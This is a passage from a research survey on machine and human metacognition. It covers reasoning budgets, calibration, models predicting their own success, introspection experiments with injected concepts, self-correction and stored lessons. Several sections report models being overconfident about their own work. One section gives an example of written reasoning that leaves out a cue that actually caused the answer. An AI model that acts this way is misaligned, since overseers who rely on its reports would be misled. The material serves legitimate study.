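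*Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) used metacognitive reinforcement learning to study how people adjust the amount of information they consider according to its cost and benefit. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (He and Lieder, 2025) reports that such models had explained strategy discovery in more participants than alternative models had, but that people differed considerably in how they learned. It added several mechanisms to the models, including rewards that learners generate internally for planning well, individual differences in how burdensome effort feels, and learning the value of acting without further planning. These additions helped the models discover strategies, but the models still did not fully match human performance. People may therefore use something besides the kind of trial and error the models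 represent.

Deliberate reflection may help people learn to plan. After every third decision, Becker and Lieder (2021) prompted people to reflect on how they had been deciding. In these preliminary results, the prompted participants learned to plan well more quickly, and their strategies improved immediately after reflection. *Systematic metacognitive reflection helps people discover far-sighted decision strategies* (Becker, Wirzberger and colleagues, 2023) followed this with an experiment on 265 people and a five-step planning task. Between sets of decisions, some participants answered questions about whether and how they had thought about what to do, while others answered unrelated questions or carried on at once. Those who reflected discovered far-sighted strategies faster.

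The unrelated questions make it less likely that a mere pause caused the benefit. Koch cites the experiment as a case of people changing a decision strategy and not just a single response. But the participants directed only part of the change, since the researchers wrote the questions and decided when to ask them. A person who would benefit from reflecting may not think to do it unprompted.

### Reasoning budgets for language models

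A language model that writes a chain of thought faces the same kind of choice at every step, since it can write more or give its final answer. The amount of thinking is usually measured in tokens, the words or word fragments that the model produces. A model overthinks when it writes more tokens than their benefit justifies, and it stops too early when further thought would still be worth the extra computation. Both judgments depend on how much a better answer matters relative to the computation it takes, so a hundred extra tokens may be wasteful in a casual conversation but well spent on a medical question.

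An agent can learn to make this choice through reinforcement learning. The reward could be 1 for a correct answer, minus a fixed penalty for each token. Suppose the mathematics agent's check takes 1,000 tokens and the penalty is 0.0001 per token, which gives the 0.10 per check in the table. Checking every problem gives 93.5% correct answers. Checking only the hard half gives 92.5% and uses half as many tokens for checking. With this penalty, checking only the hard half earns a higher average reward.

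The per-token penalty strongly affects what the model learns. At zero, the reward doesn't discourage useless checks. At 0.00035 per token, even checking a hard problem has a net value of 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.35 = −0.05. A model trained with that penalty should learn never to check, and its accuracy on the same mixture of problems would fall to 77.5%. Someone who looked only at the reward could mistake this for successful training.

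The choice of practice problems also matters, for much the same reason as in Krueger and colleagues' first experiment. If the model fails every problem however long it reasons, extra reasoning brings only a penalty, and training favours short answers. The model could then keep giving short answers to problems on which longer reasoning would help. Problems that the model solves with more thought and fails with less are better practice, because the reward then depends on how well it chose how long to reason.

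A simpler approach is to stop the model when its latest stretch of reasoning has not changed its provisional answer. This may save many tokens, but it can fail in the same way as looking one step ahead, because several steps in a long proof or calculation may settle the answer only when combined. Any rule that depends on the model's confidence will also be affected by errors in that confidence, and more reasoning helps only if the model can use it to correct a mistake.

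As an agent gets better at solving problems, its rule for how much to reason can become outdated. Suppose training raises its chance of solving a hard problem without a check from 0.60 to 0.85, while checking still raises that chance to 0.90. After a 0.10 penalty for checking, the net value of a check falls from 0.20 to −0.05. If the agent kept its old rule, it would go on checking every hard problem and lose part of the benefit of its training, so it would have to relearn when to think.

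## How accurately systems know their own reasoning

An agent can follow a sensible rule for when to check its answers and still waste most of its checks if it misjudges which answers are likely to be wrong. Predicting whether an answer is right is only one way an agent might know its own reasoning. The mathematics agent might also report how it reached its answer to a seating problem, for example by fixing one person's seat and arranging the others, or detect an internal state while it works, such as an unusual pattern in the numbers its network is computing. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having another. A student can be sure that her answer is wrong without knowing where she made the mistake, and her teacher may predict her mark accurately without knowing what she was thinking.

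### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Discrimination, or metacognitive sensitivity, is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.5 when confidence is random and reaches 1 when every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one.

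An agent can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose the mathematics agent gets 60 of 100 hard problems and 95 of 100 easy ones right, for an overall accuracy of 77.5%. If it states 77.5% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for the 45 wrong answers as for the 155 right ones. With the figures used earlier, the best it can do using its confidence is to check every answer, even though checking only the hard problems would give a better result.

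*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a similar example. One model states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Another states 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second model has the larger calibration error, but its confidence is far more useful because it shows which answers to trust.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes an agent that states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The agent is very overconfident, but an engineer with a record of its results could correct for this by reading "99%" as "wrong". Relabelling would not help an agent that states 77.5% confidence whether it is right or wrong. For an agent that keeps a record of its results, poor discrimination between right and wrong answers is therefore a more serious fault than overconfidence.

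Discrimination is hard to compare across tasks, because an agent that is better at a task usually has better evidence on which to base its confidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how observers tell two kinds of stimulus apart, offers a correction. On a task with two possible answers, A and B, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of B items that the agent calls B, F is the share of A items that it wrongly calls B, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, d′ is about 2. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the agent's confidence ratings. If it is 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, known as the M-ratio, is 0.7, and the agent's confidence has captured only part of the evidence behind its answers. A ratio above 1 would mean, according to *Metacognition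 in LLMs* (2026), that its confidence draws on information its answers did not use.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, found that the company's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. This skill partly carried over to other tasks, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. Calibration also depends on how a model is asked for its confidence. Models that state their confidence in words are mostly overconfident, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

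Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratio of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Over at least 10,000 trials per model and task, the ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. The models' confidence carried a good deal of information about whether they were right, but always less than an ideal observer's would have. In one comparison, DeepSeek's confidence scored higher than Mistral's by AUROC but lower by M-ratio. Its AUROC was higher only because DeepSeek was doing an easier task.

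These were short judgements with two possible answers, very different from a counting problem. Cacioli argues that the M-ratio is not well defined for open-ended questions. He instead measures how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness the model's confidence removes. In four small models answering trivia questions, confidence removed 15% to 30% of that uncertainty, and the most accurate model had the least informative confidence. That inverse pattern disappeared on a second set of questions.

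Cacioli also had to correct his earlier results. The grading program had marked 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's as wrong, mostly because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With better grading, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative fell to third of four. A faulty answer key can similarly mislead an agent that learns about itself from its results, by making its self-knowledge look worse than it is.

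### Predicting success on long tasks

An agent that could predict failure before starting a long task could avoid wasted work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports an experiment in which models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most gave higher estimates for the tasks they could do than for the ones they couldn't.

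The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. They chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. Sonnet's AUROC had not improved, so experience had made it more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do. Rating their memories had a similar effect on the people who were choosing what to restudy. The models' choices were generally reasonable given their own estimates. They failed mainly because those estimates were too high, as did the students who stopped studying when they felt sure.

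In a third experiment, models worked on 499 software problems with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models gained information about a problem. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

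In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three later models on 100 harder software tasks. One instance of a model wrote the code, and a separate instance of the same model estimated the chance that it worked. Some estimates came before the attempt, when the estimating instance could read only the task and the existing code, and others came after it reviewed the finished solution.

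| Model | Predicted success after review | Actual success | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution did not improve discrimination and may have made it slightly worse, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code raises the reviewer's confidence. On one task, the estimated chance of success before the attempt was 45%, with a correct warning about the main risk. After review, the estimate rose to 82%, but the code failed.

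Doubts that arise during the work may not help much either. Confidence fell during the task in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, but it fell by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026), which studied agents on long research tasks, recommends letting an agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to try again, instead of interrupting it when its confidence drops.

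Newer models solve more of these tasks, so the gap between predicted and actual success may shrink without any gain in self-knowledge. A model that always predicts a 75% chance of success will look well calibrated once it succeeds on 75% of the tasks.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

The mathematics agent could predict its errors without observing itself. It might have read that language models are bad at counting problems, or learned from a list of its past results. An outsider could use the same sources. A model has privileged access if it can also use information about itself that an outsider cannot get.

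In the usual test, researchers train two models, A and B, on the same record of A's behaviour, then ask both to predict what A will do on new questions. If A predicts better, it must be using something besides the record. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder and colleagues, reports that models predicted properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts better than a second model that had learned the same facts about them.

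An agent with this kind of privileged access may still not know its own reasoning. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could succeed by simulating itself, working out what it would answer and then describing it. For example, the mathematics agent could predict the last digit of its solution by solving the problem. Its access would be privileged because only the agent can run its own computation, but the prediction would not show where its method goes wrong.

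*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), by Song and colleagues, applied the comparison to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each model wrote a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judged which it had been, while other models judged the same sentence from the same information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than they judged that of other models. An outsider can often recognise a high temperature because the sentence is odd.

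Song and colleagues also studied models' judgements about language. Models did seem to have an advantage in predicting their own judgements, but *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that similarity between models explained most of it. Similar models predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself.

The two sets of results are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues used prompts in the temperature study. Temperature is also a hard test, since software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, and the network may contain no information about the setting. The evidence suggests that training can give a model some advantage in predicting its own answers, but that this advantage doesn't extend to everything about how it produces them.

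### Detecting an injected concept

An experimenter can judge a system's report about its internal state only by knowing what that state was. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore created the state himself. As a network processes text, each layer computes numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it read a request to talk about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for requests about other words. He used the difference to represent the word's concept, and added it to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

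A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent reply that first reported an injection and only then named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. The injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean was calm.

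Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large models with public weights. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Llama 3.1 405B's highest rates were 32% for reporting an injection and 13% for naming the right concept. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), but samples this small could miss a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

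When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a common, concrete word. Some of the apparent detections may not be real. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the more convincing settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. It reported an injection in itself more often than that at the same setting, so the researchers believe that some of the detection is real.

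*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the separation between noticing an injection and naming it. In the model it examined, the two abilities depended on largely different mechanisms. The model could notice injections only after certain training. Before that, it reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another model, false alarms nearly disappeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

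Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's main experiment, something is odd only on the trials with altered activations, so a model could answer correctly by detecting only that something is odd. The researchers therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the activations were left alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often misclassified these prompts as altered activations. Given a choice between an altered prompt, altered activations and no alteration, neither model reliably distinguished the two kinds of alteration.

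The result does not show that Claude would have failed, because Singh and colleagues could not alter its activations. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could repeat a sentence and report a concept that he had injected while they were reading it. This suggests that they can distinguish an injected concept from the text they are reading. Even a general sense that something is odd could help the mathematics agent by prompting it to check its work, though the agent would still miss most disturbances and would not know where to look.

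Singh and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can monitor and control chosen activations. The researchers sorted sentences by how strongly each one activated a chosen pattern in a model. The model saw some sentences with their labels and then had to label new ones. It performed well above chance, and it could also shift the pattern to some extent on request.

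Singh and colleagues found that the words alone were enough to predict the labels. If a pattern is strong for sentences about wrongdoing, a model can label sentences correctly by reading them and strengthen the pattern by writing about wrongdoing. When the researchers used an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always choosing the more common label.

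Lindsey's own evidence of control avoids part of this problem because he kept the written text the same. He told models to write a particular sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The activations for that word were stronger when models were told to think about it, but they stayed above their normal level even when models were told not to, so the control was only partial.

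### Whether stated reasoning matches the causes of an answer

Suppose someone asks the mathematics agent how many ways nine people can sit at a round table if two particular people can't sit next to each other, and adds that a teacher thinks the answer is 35,280. The agent writes out several steps and arrives at 35,280 without mentioning the teacher. The right answer is 30,240. An experimenter can run the problem many times with the note about the teacher and many times without it. If the agent usually answers 30,240 without the note, then the note was a cause of the error that the agent left out of its written reasoning.

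An agent that learns from an inaccurate account of its own reasoning would draw the wrong lesson. It might practise counting, for example, when it should learn to distrust suggestions. Lindsey notes that models can fail to describe accurately how they carry out calculations. People also often invent explanations for their behaviour, as Singh and colleagues point out, so they are not a reliable standard either.

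Models can correctly describe some causes of their choices. In an experiment cited by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a choice. The models reported these weights accurately, though they could not have guessed them from common sense. They might still have been recalling what they learned in training rather than observing a decision as they made it.

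Lindsey found that a model's account of its own output can depend on its earlier activations as well as the text. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation where it made no sense, as if Claude Opus 4.1 had said it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended, claiming an intention that Lindsey had planted.

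*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests models' explanations by changing the prompt, much as in the teacher's note example, and trains models to predict the effects of such changes. After training, two small models predicted their own behavior much better, including on prompts from a source not used in training. But each model predicted the other just as well when trained on the other's results. The improvement came from the experimental results used in training, and the study found no sign that the models had privileged access to their own reasoning.

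### Where outside measurement serves better

The same result suggests that an agent should base notes about its weaknesses on its scores. If the mathematics agent has solved 60% of its counting problems and 95% of its multiplications, "weak at counting problems" is a sound note whoever writes it. A self-description written without consulting those results is less trustworthy. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared twelve models' self-descriptions with predictions from an outside view and concluded that what language models say about themselves is generic.

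A record of results can also correct the agent's confidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while rescaling its original estimates to fit the results reduced it to 0.01. Rescaling did not make the model better at recognising bad code. Its AUROC was 0.58, so most of its corrected estimates would have to lie fairly close to its overall success rate of 35%.

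Training on results may go further. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks, rewarding it when the confidence it stated at each step matched whether the whole attempt eventually succeeded. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no drop in task success. It could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. This confidence could therefore help the mathematics agent choose what to practise or when to ask for help, but it would be less useful for deciding which of two solutions to the same problem to keep.

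Reports about internal states are the least dependable of the three kinds of self-knowledge and the easiest to replace. An engineer can measure a network's activations directly to see whether they are unusual. Training may eventually make the reports more useful. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report their own low-level signals and found that the parts of the network that detect anomalies also helped produce these reports.

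Outside measurement also has limits. A 60% success rate on counting problems doesn't show whether the agent solved a particular one correctly, and an unfamiliar kind of problem has no success rate yet. In both cases, the agent's confidence may be the best evidence available until someone checks the answer. If nobody ever checks, the agent cannot find out how far to trust its confidence, and a record based on its own judgments will repeat its mistakes.

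## Learning from one's own reasoning errors

When someone marks the mathematics agent's answers, the agent learns which ones were wrong but not why. It may have misread a question, used a formula that doesn't apply or made an arithmetic mistake, and each of these needs a different remedy. Long before language models, researchers built systems that looked for and repaired their own errors. Those systems had trouble telling real errors from false alarms and choosing repairs that did no further damage, and language-model agents still face both difficulties.

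### The metacognitive loop

In *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis (2005) proposed a metacognitive loop in which an agent notices an anomaly, assesses it and guides a solution into place. An anomaly is any departure from what the agent expected, so the loop depends on the agent having expectations. One of their examples is a driverless vehicle that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. If the vehicle had expected to move forward and compared this with its actual progress, it could have known it was stuck without detecting the fence.

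The agent assesses an anomaly by comparing it with a list of known kinds, each with possible repairs. If nothing on the list matches, it can ask for help, try things at random, put the task on hold or give up. It also monitors the repair. Anderson and Perlis describe a dialogue program, ALFRED, that repeats its question when the user doesn't reply. If there is still no reply, ALFRED asks whether everything is all right, and then stops expecting an answer. The module that runs the loop can trigger learning in other parts of the system but does not itself learn, so the agent gets no better at handling anomalies in general.

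In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) tested the loop on agents whose rewards suddenly changed. Each agent moved around an 8 × 8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. It used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent estimates how much reward each move from each square will eventually bring and corrects the estimate after every move. It had a 5% chance of moving at random and otherwise took the move with the highest estimate. After 10,000 moves, the researchers changed the rewards and let the agent continue for another 10,000. They tried 22 changes and ran each one 20 times.

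An ordinary Q-learner eventually adapts to a large change, but it can take a long time. Suppose one corner gives a reward of 10 and the other a penalty of 10, and then the two swap. The agent keeps heading for the corner that now gives the penalty. It also avoids the corner that now gives the reward, so it is unlikely to discover the improvement.

After three unexpected rewards, the simplest version of the loop discarded everything the agent had learned. This helped a great deal after large changes but did harm after small ones. For example, when rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places, the agent discarded estimates that were still nearly right. A more careful version scored how serious each anomaly was. It started again only if the combined score of three anomalies passed a threshold, and otherwise made the agent explore more for a while.

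The researchers measured performance as the agent's average reward divided by the best possible average. After the changes, the ordinary learner scored 0.530, the simplest loop 0.545 and the careful loop 0.567. The careful loop therefore scored about 7% higher than the ordinary learner, in a very small world. The researchers designed it after seeing how simpler loops performed on the same 22 changes, so it might do less well on others.

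The value of a response also depended on when they measured it. Another version reacted to anomalies by making 80% of its next 2,000 moves at random. It scored only 0.510 over the whole period after the change, worse than making no special response. Over the last 2,000 moves, however, it scored 0.70 against the ordinary learner's 0.60, because it had learned more about its new surroundings from the random moves.

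Anderson and colleagues also give a condition for when the loop improves performance, leaving aside the computation it takes:

D × V > F × I,

where D is the number of real problems the agent detects, V is the average benefit of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average loss from responding to one. A version with more sensitive detection showed why false alarms matter. It reacted faster to large changes, but it sometimes discarded what it had learned three or four times in a single run.

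*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) applies the same approach to reinforcement learning. Its agent monitors how stable its own learning is and restricts further learning when the process appears unreliable.

### Meta-AQUA and the causes of an error

The agents on the grid could detect that their estimates were out of date, but they did not identify which piece of reasoning had failed. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, had already built a program that did, called Meta-AQUA. It reads simple computer-generated stories and tries to explain the odd events in them, keeping a record of how it reached each explanation. When an explanation turns out to be wrong or missing, it examines the record to find the cause, decides what it needs to learn, and chooses which learning methods to use and in what order.

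In one story given to the program Meta-AQUA, a police dog barks at a rug. The program has two explanations for why dogs bark. They bark at living things that threaten them and, as it learned from an earlier story, at containers with drugs inside. A rug is neither alive nor a container, so the program finds no explanation. Later in the story, drugs turn out to have been hidden under the rug.

Meta-AQUA cannot at first determine whether it lacked the explanation or failed to find it in memory. Both problems can produce the same failure, but only the first requires new knowledge. The program begins to learn the new explanation and, while storing it, finds the similar one from the earlier story. It merges the two and files the result under hiding places, where it will find it next time. Its attempt to acquire knowledge thus leads it to reorganise what it already has.

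The order of the repairs matters because one learning method can undo another. In an example from Cox and Ram, one method deletes every memory at or below a certain level of confidence, and another raises the confidence of useful memories. If deletion runs first, it will remove some of the memories that the other method would have saved.

The researchers compared three versions of Meta-AQUA on 166 stories, divided into six runs. One version planned its learning, another applied its learning methods in random order, and the third did not learn. The program earned one point for asking a question about an odd or interesting event, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researchers judged the answer correct. Average scores per run were 93.67 with planning, 76.00 with random ordering and 46.67 without learning. The planning version scored highest in every run. In the fourth run, it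 learned on only 8 occasions and gave 25 correct answers, while the random-order version learned on 26 occasions and gave 7 correct answers.

The paper's abstract also states that learning in an arbitrary order can be worse than not learning at all, but the evidence for this is thin. In the run that the paper reports story by story, it happened on one story, where random ordering scored 6 points and no learning scored 7. Random ordering had a higher total than no learning in all six runs. The experiment does show that badly coordinated learning wastes much of its potential.

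Two other features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about self-knowledge. The random version still diagnosed its failures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the diagnosis contributed. Meta-AQUA also never checked whether its lessons worked, because Cox and Ram left that step for later. It could do without the check because the stories supplied the right explanations, which is a large advantage over an agent that has to judge its own answers.

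### Correcting answers with and without outside feedback

Outside feedback is information about a model's answer from a source other than the model itself. When a language model writes a program, a test can fail or the computer can return an error message, as happened when GPT-4 wrote Minecraft programs for Voyager. Either result shows that something needs fixing, and often where. Without such feedback, the model has to judge its own answer, and if it misjudges a right answer, it may replace it with a wrong one.

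The effect of a round of correction depends on both kinds of change. If p is the share of answers that are right at first, f is the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)f − ps.

Suppose the mathematics agent gets 80% of its problems right, then repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It gains 4 percentage points and loses 8, so its accuracy falls to 76%. The more accurate the agent is initially, the more cautious it has to be about changing its answers. At 95% accuracy, revision helps only if the agent repairs wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

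In 2023, models generally failed this test. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers, find problems and answer again. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4 after two rounds. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%. This procedure sets s in the formula to zero, because the model never revises a right answer.

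Training can improve the balance between repaired and spoiled answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method called SCoRe. Before this training, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems right at the first attempt. When asked to correct itself, it repaired its answers to 4.6% of all the problems and spoiled its answers to 15.8%, so its accuracy fell to 41.4%.

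Fine-tuning the model on examples of successful correction helped little, because the model mostly learned to leave its first answer unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts can have the same result, since a model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, without learning to correct anything.

SCoRe tries to prevent this by training in two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for good second attempts, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. The second attempts therefore become different from the first, and the model has realistic errors to practise on. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. The trained model scored 60.0% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. Most of the improvement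 in its self-correction came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which it now did on only 1.4% of the problems. It corrected wrong answers on 5.8% of the problems, only slightly more than before.

The trained model corrects itself without outside feedback, but it learned to do so from rewards based on the correct answers. This approach is reasonable in mathematics, where answer keys are plentiful. It is less clear how an agent could learn to correct itself in a field where people can't easily judge which second attempts are better.

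A model may also fail to correct an error even when it has the knowledge to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier text. Across 14 models, the rate of correction was on average about 64% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models evidently were able to find these errors. Tsui suggests that the examples used to train such models seldom contain a mistake followed by its correction, while reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own mistakes and trains it on the outcome.

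Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train many models to reason at length, and these models often check a step or abandon an approach without prompting. The 2023 result therefore no longer holds as a general claim that models cannot correct their reasoning. But the difficulty it identified persists on longer tasks. In 2026 tests by Kaddour and colleagues, recent models that reviewed finished code were little better than chance at telling working solutions from failed ones. An agent with such poor judgement would have little basis for deciding which solutions to rewrite.

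### Habits that make learning possible

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. If the mathematics agent never goes back to an earlier step, no reward can teach it that going back is useful. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* to explain why some models gain much more from the same training than others.

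They trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 7 and 10 and the target is 24. The researchers looked for four habits:

- Verification is checking a result, for instance working out that (7 − 5) × 10 + 2 makes 22 and so misses the target.
- Backtracking is dropping that attempt and trying another.
- Setting a subgoal is deciding to make 12 first.
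- Backward chaining is starting from the target and noticing that 24 is 2 × 12, which leads to (7 − 5) × (10 + 2).

Two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, went through the same reinforcement learning. Afterward, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen verified its results and backtracked fairly often, while Llama rarely did either. A much larger Llama model showed more of these habits, though it still backtracked little.

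The researchers then primed the models by briefly training them on worked examples before reinforcement learning. After priming with examples that displayed the habits, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Priming with meaningless filler of the same length had no such effect, so the benefit did not come merely from getting Llama to write more. During reinforcement learning, the models kept the habits that helped in Countdown, chiefly verification and backtracking, and tended to lose the others.

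Priming Llama worked about as well with examples that ended in wrong answers, provided they showed the habits of checking results and trying again. A failed attempt can demonstrate both habits. The examples did not have to teach Llama the solutions, because later training would reward correct answers.

The evidence is narrow because it comes from small models and a game in which a computer can check every answer. Backtracking is also unusually helpful in this game, which players solve largely by trial and error. Still, the finding suggests that an agent's early habits partly determine how much it can later learn from its errors. A model that never checks its work or backtracks could look incapable of improvement when it only needs those habits to start improving.

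### Keeping the lessons

After working out what went wrong, the mathematics agent still has to store the lesson in a form that will help with later problems. A full record of its reasoning on one seating problem would take up a lot of the prompt, and most of it would be about nine particular people. A note such as "Be careful when counting" would be too general to help with any counting problem.

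In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) aimed for something between the two. A model solves a problem, reviews its solution and writes down reusable steps as short named procedures. One procedure might be to count the arrangements that break a rule and subtract them from the total, which quickly solves the problem of the two people who can't sit together. The model adds these procedures to a handbook, and the scaffold puts the relevant ones into the prompt for each new problem.

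With the handbook, models matched or improved on their usual accuracy in competition mathematics while writing up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens, because they no longer had to work out the same methods from scratch. The 46% is the largest saving, and it doesn't count the tokens the models read in the handbook entries. In a second experiment, a model extracted procedures from its earlier attempts at a problem and then tried the problem again. It was up to 10% more accurate than when it criticised and revised its previous answer. The scaffold chose the handbook entries before the model began to reason, so the model could not look up a procedure when it got stuck.

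*Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes MARS, a system that concentrates on failures. For each wrong answer, an analyser model receives the question, the correct answer, and the first model's answer and reasoning. It classifies the failure as one of six kinds, such as a misreading, a calculation error or a gap in knowledge. The analyser records where the reasoning first went wrong, so if a misunderstanding led to a calculation error, it records the misunderstanding.

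MARS then groups the failures by topic and question type and writes advice for each group. Some advice consists of principles, which warn against common mistakes, and some of procedures, which set out steps to follow. A final version uses whichever form, or combination of the two, worked best for each group on a separate set of questions. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on four benchmarks. In "vote", the model answers five times and the most common answer is used. In "revise", it criticises and rewrites its answer.

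| Benchmark and method | No advice | Principles | Procedures | Both | Chosen by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics in 11 languages (MGSM), vote | 63.5 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA), revise | 36.4 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 32.7 | 49.1 |
| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), vote | 33.3 | 33.6 | 34.6 | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam), revise | 4.6 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 7.1 |

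On the science questions, principles and procedures each helped on their own, but using both made the model do worse than no advice. Meta-AQUA's learning methods could similarly interfere with each other. Cox and Ram dealt with this by having the program reason about what each method would do. Hou and colleagues tested the alternatives on new questions and kept the best, which is simpler but requires more questions with known answers.

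The gains are also much smaller on the olympiad problems than on school mathematics, perhaps partly because a reminder can prevent a careless slip but can't supply an idea the model lacks. But the two tests used different models (GPT-3.5 for school mathematics and science, GPT-4o for the other two), which may also have contributed to the gap. Both models were old by 2026, and newer ones may already avoid many of the mistakes that the advice is meant to prevent.

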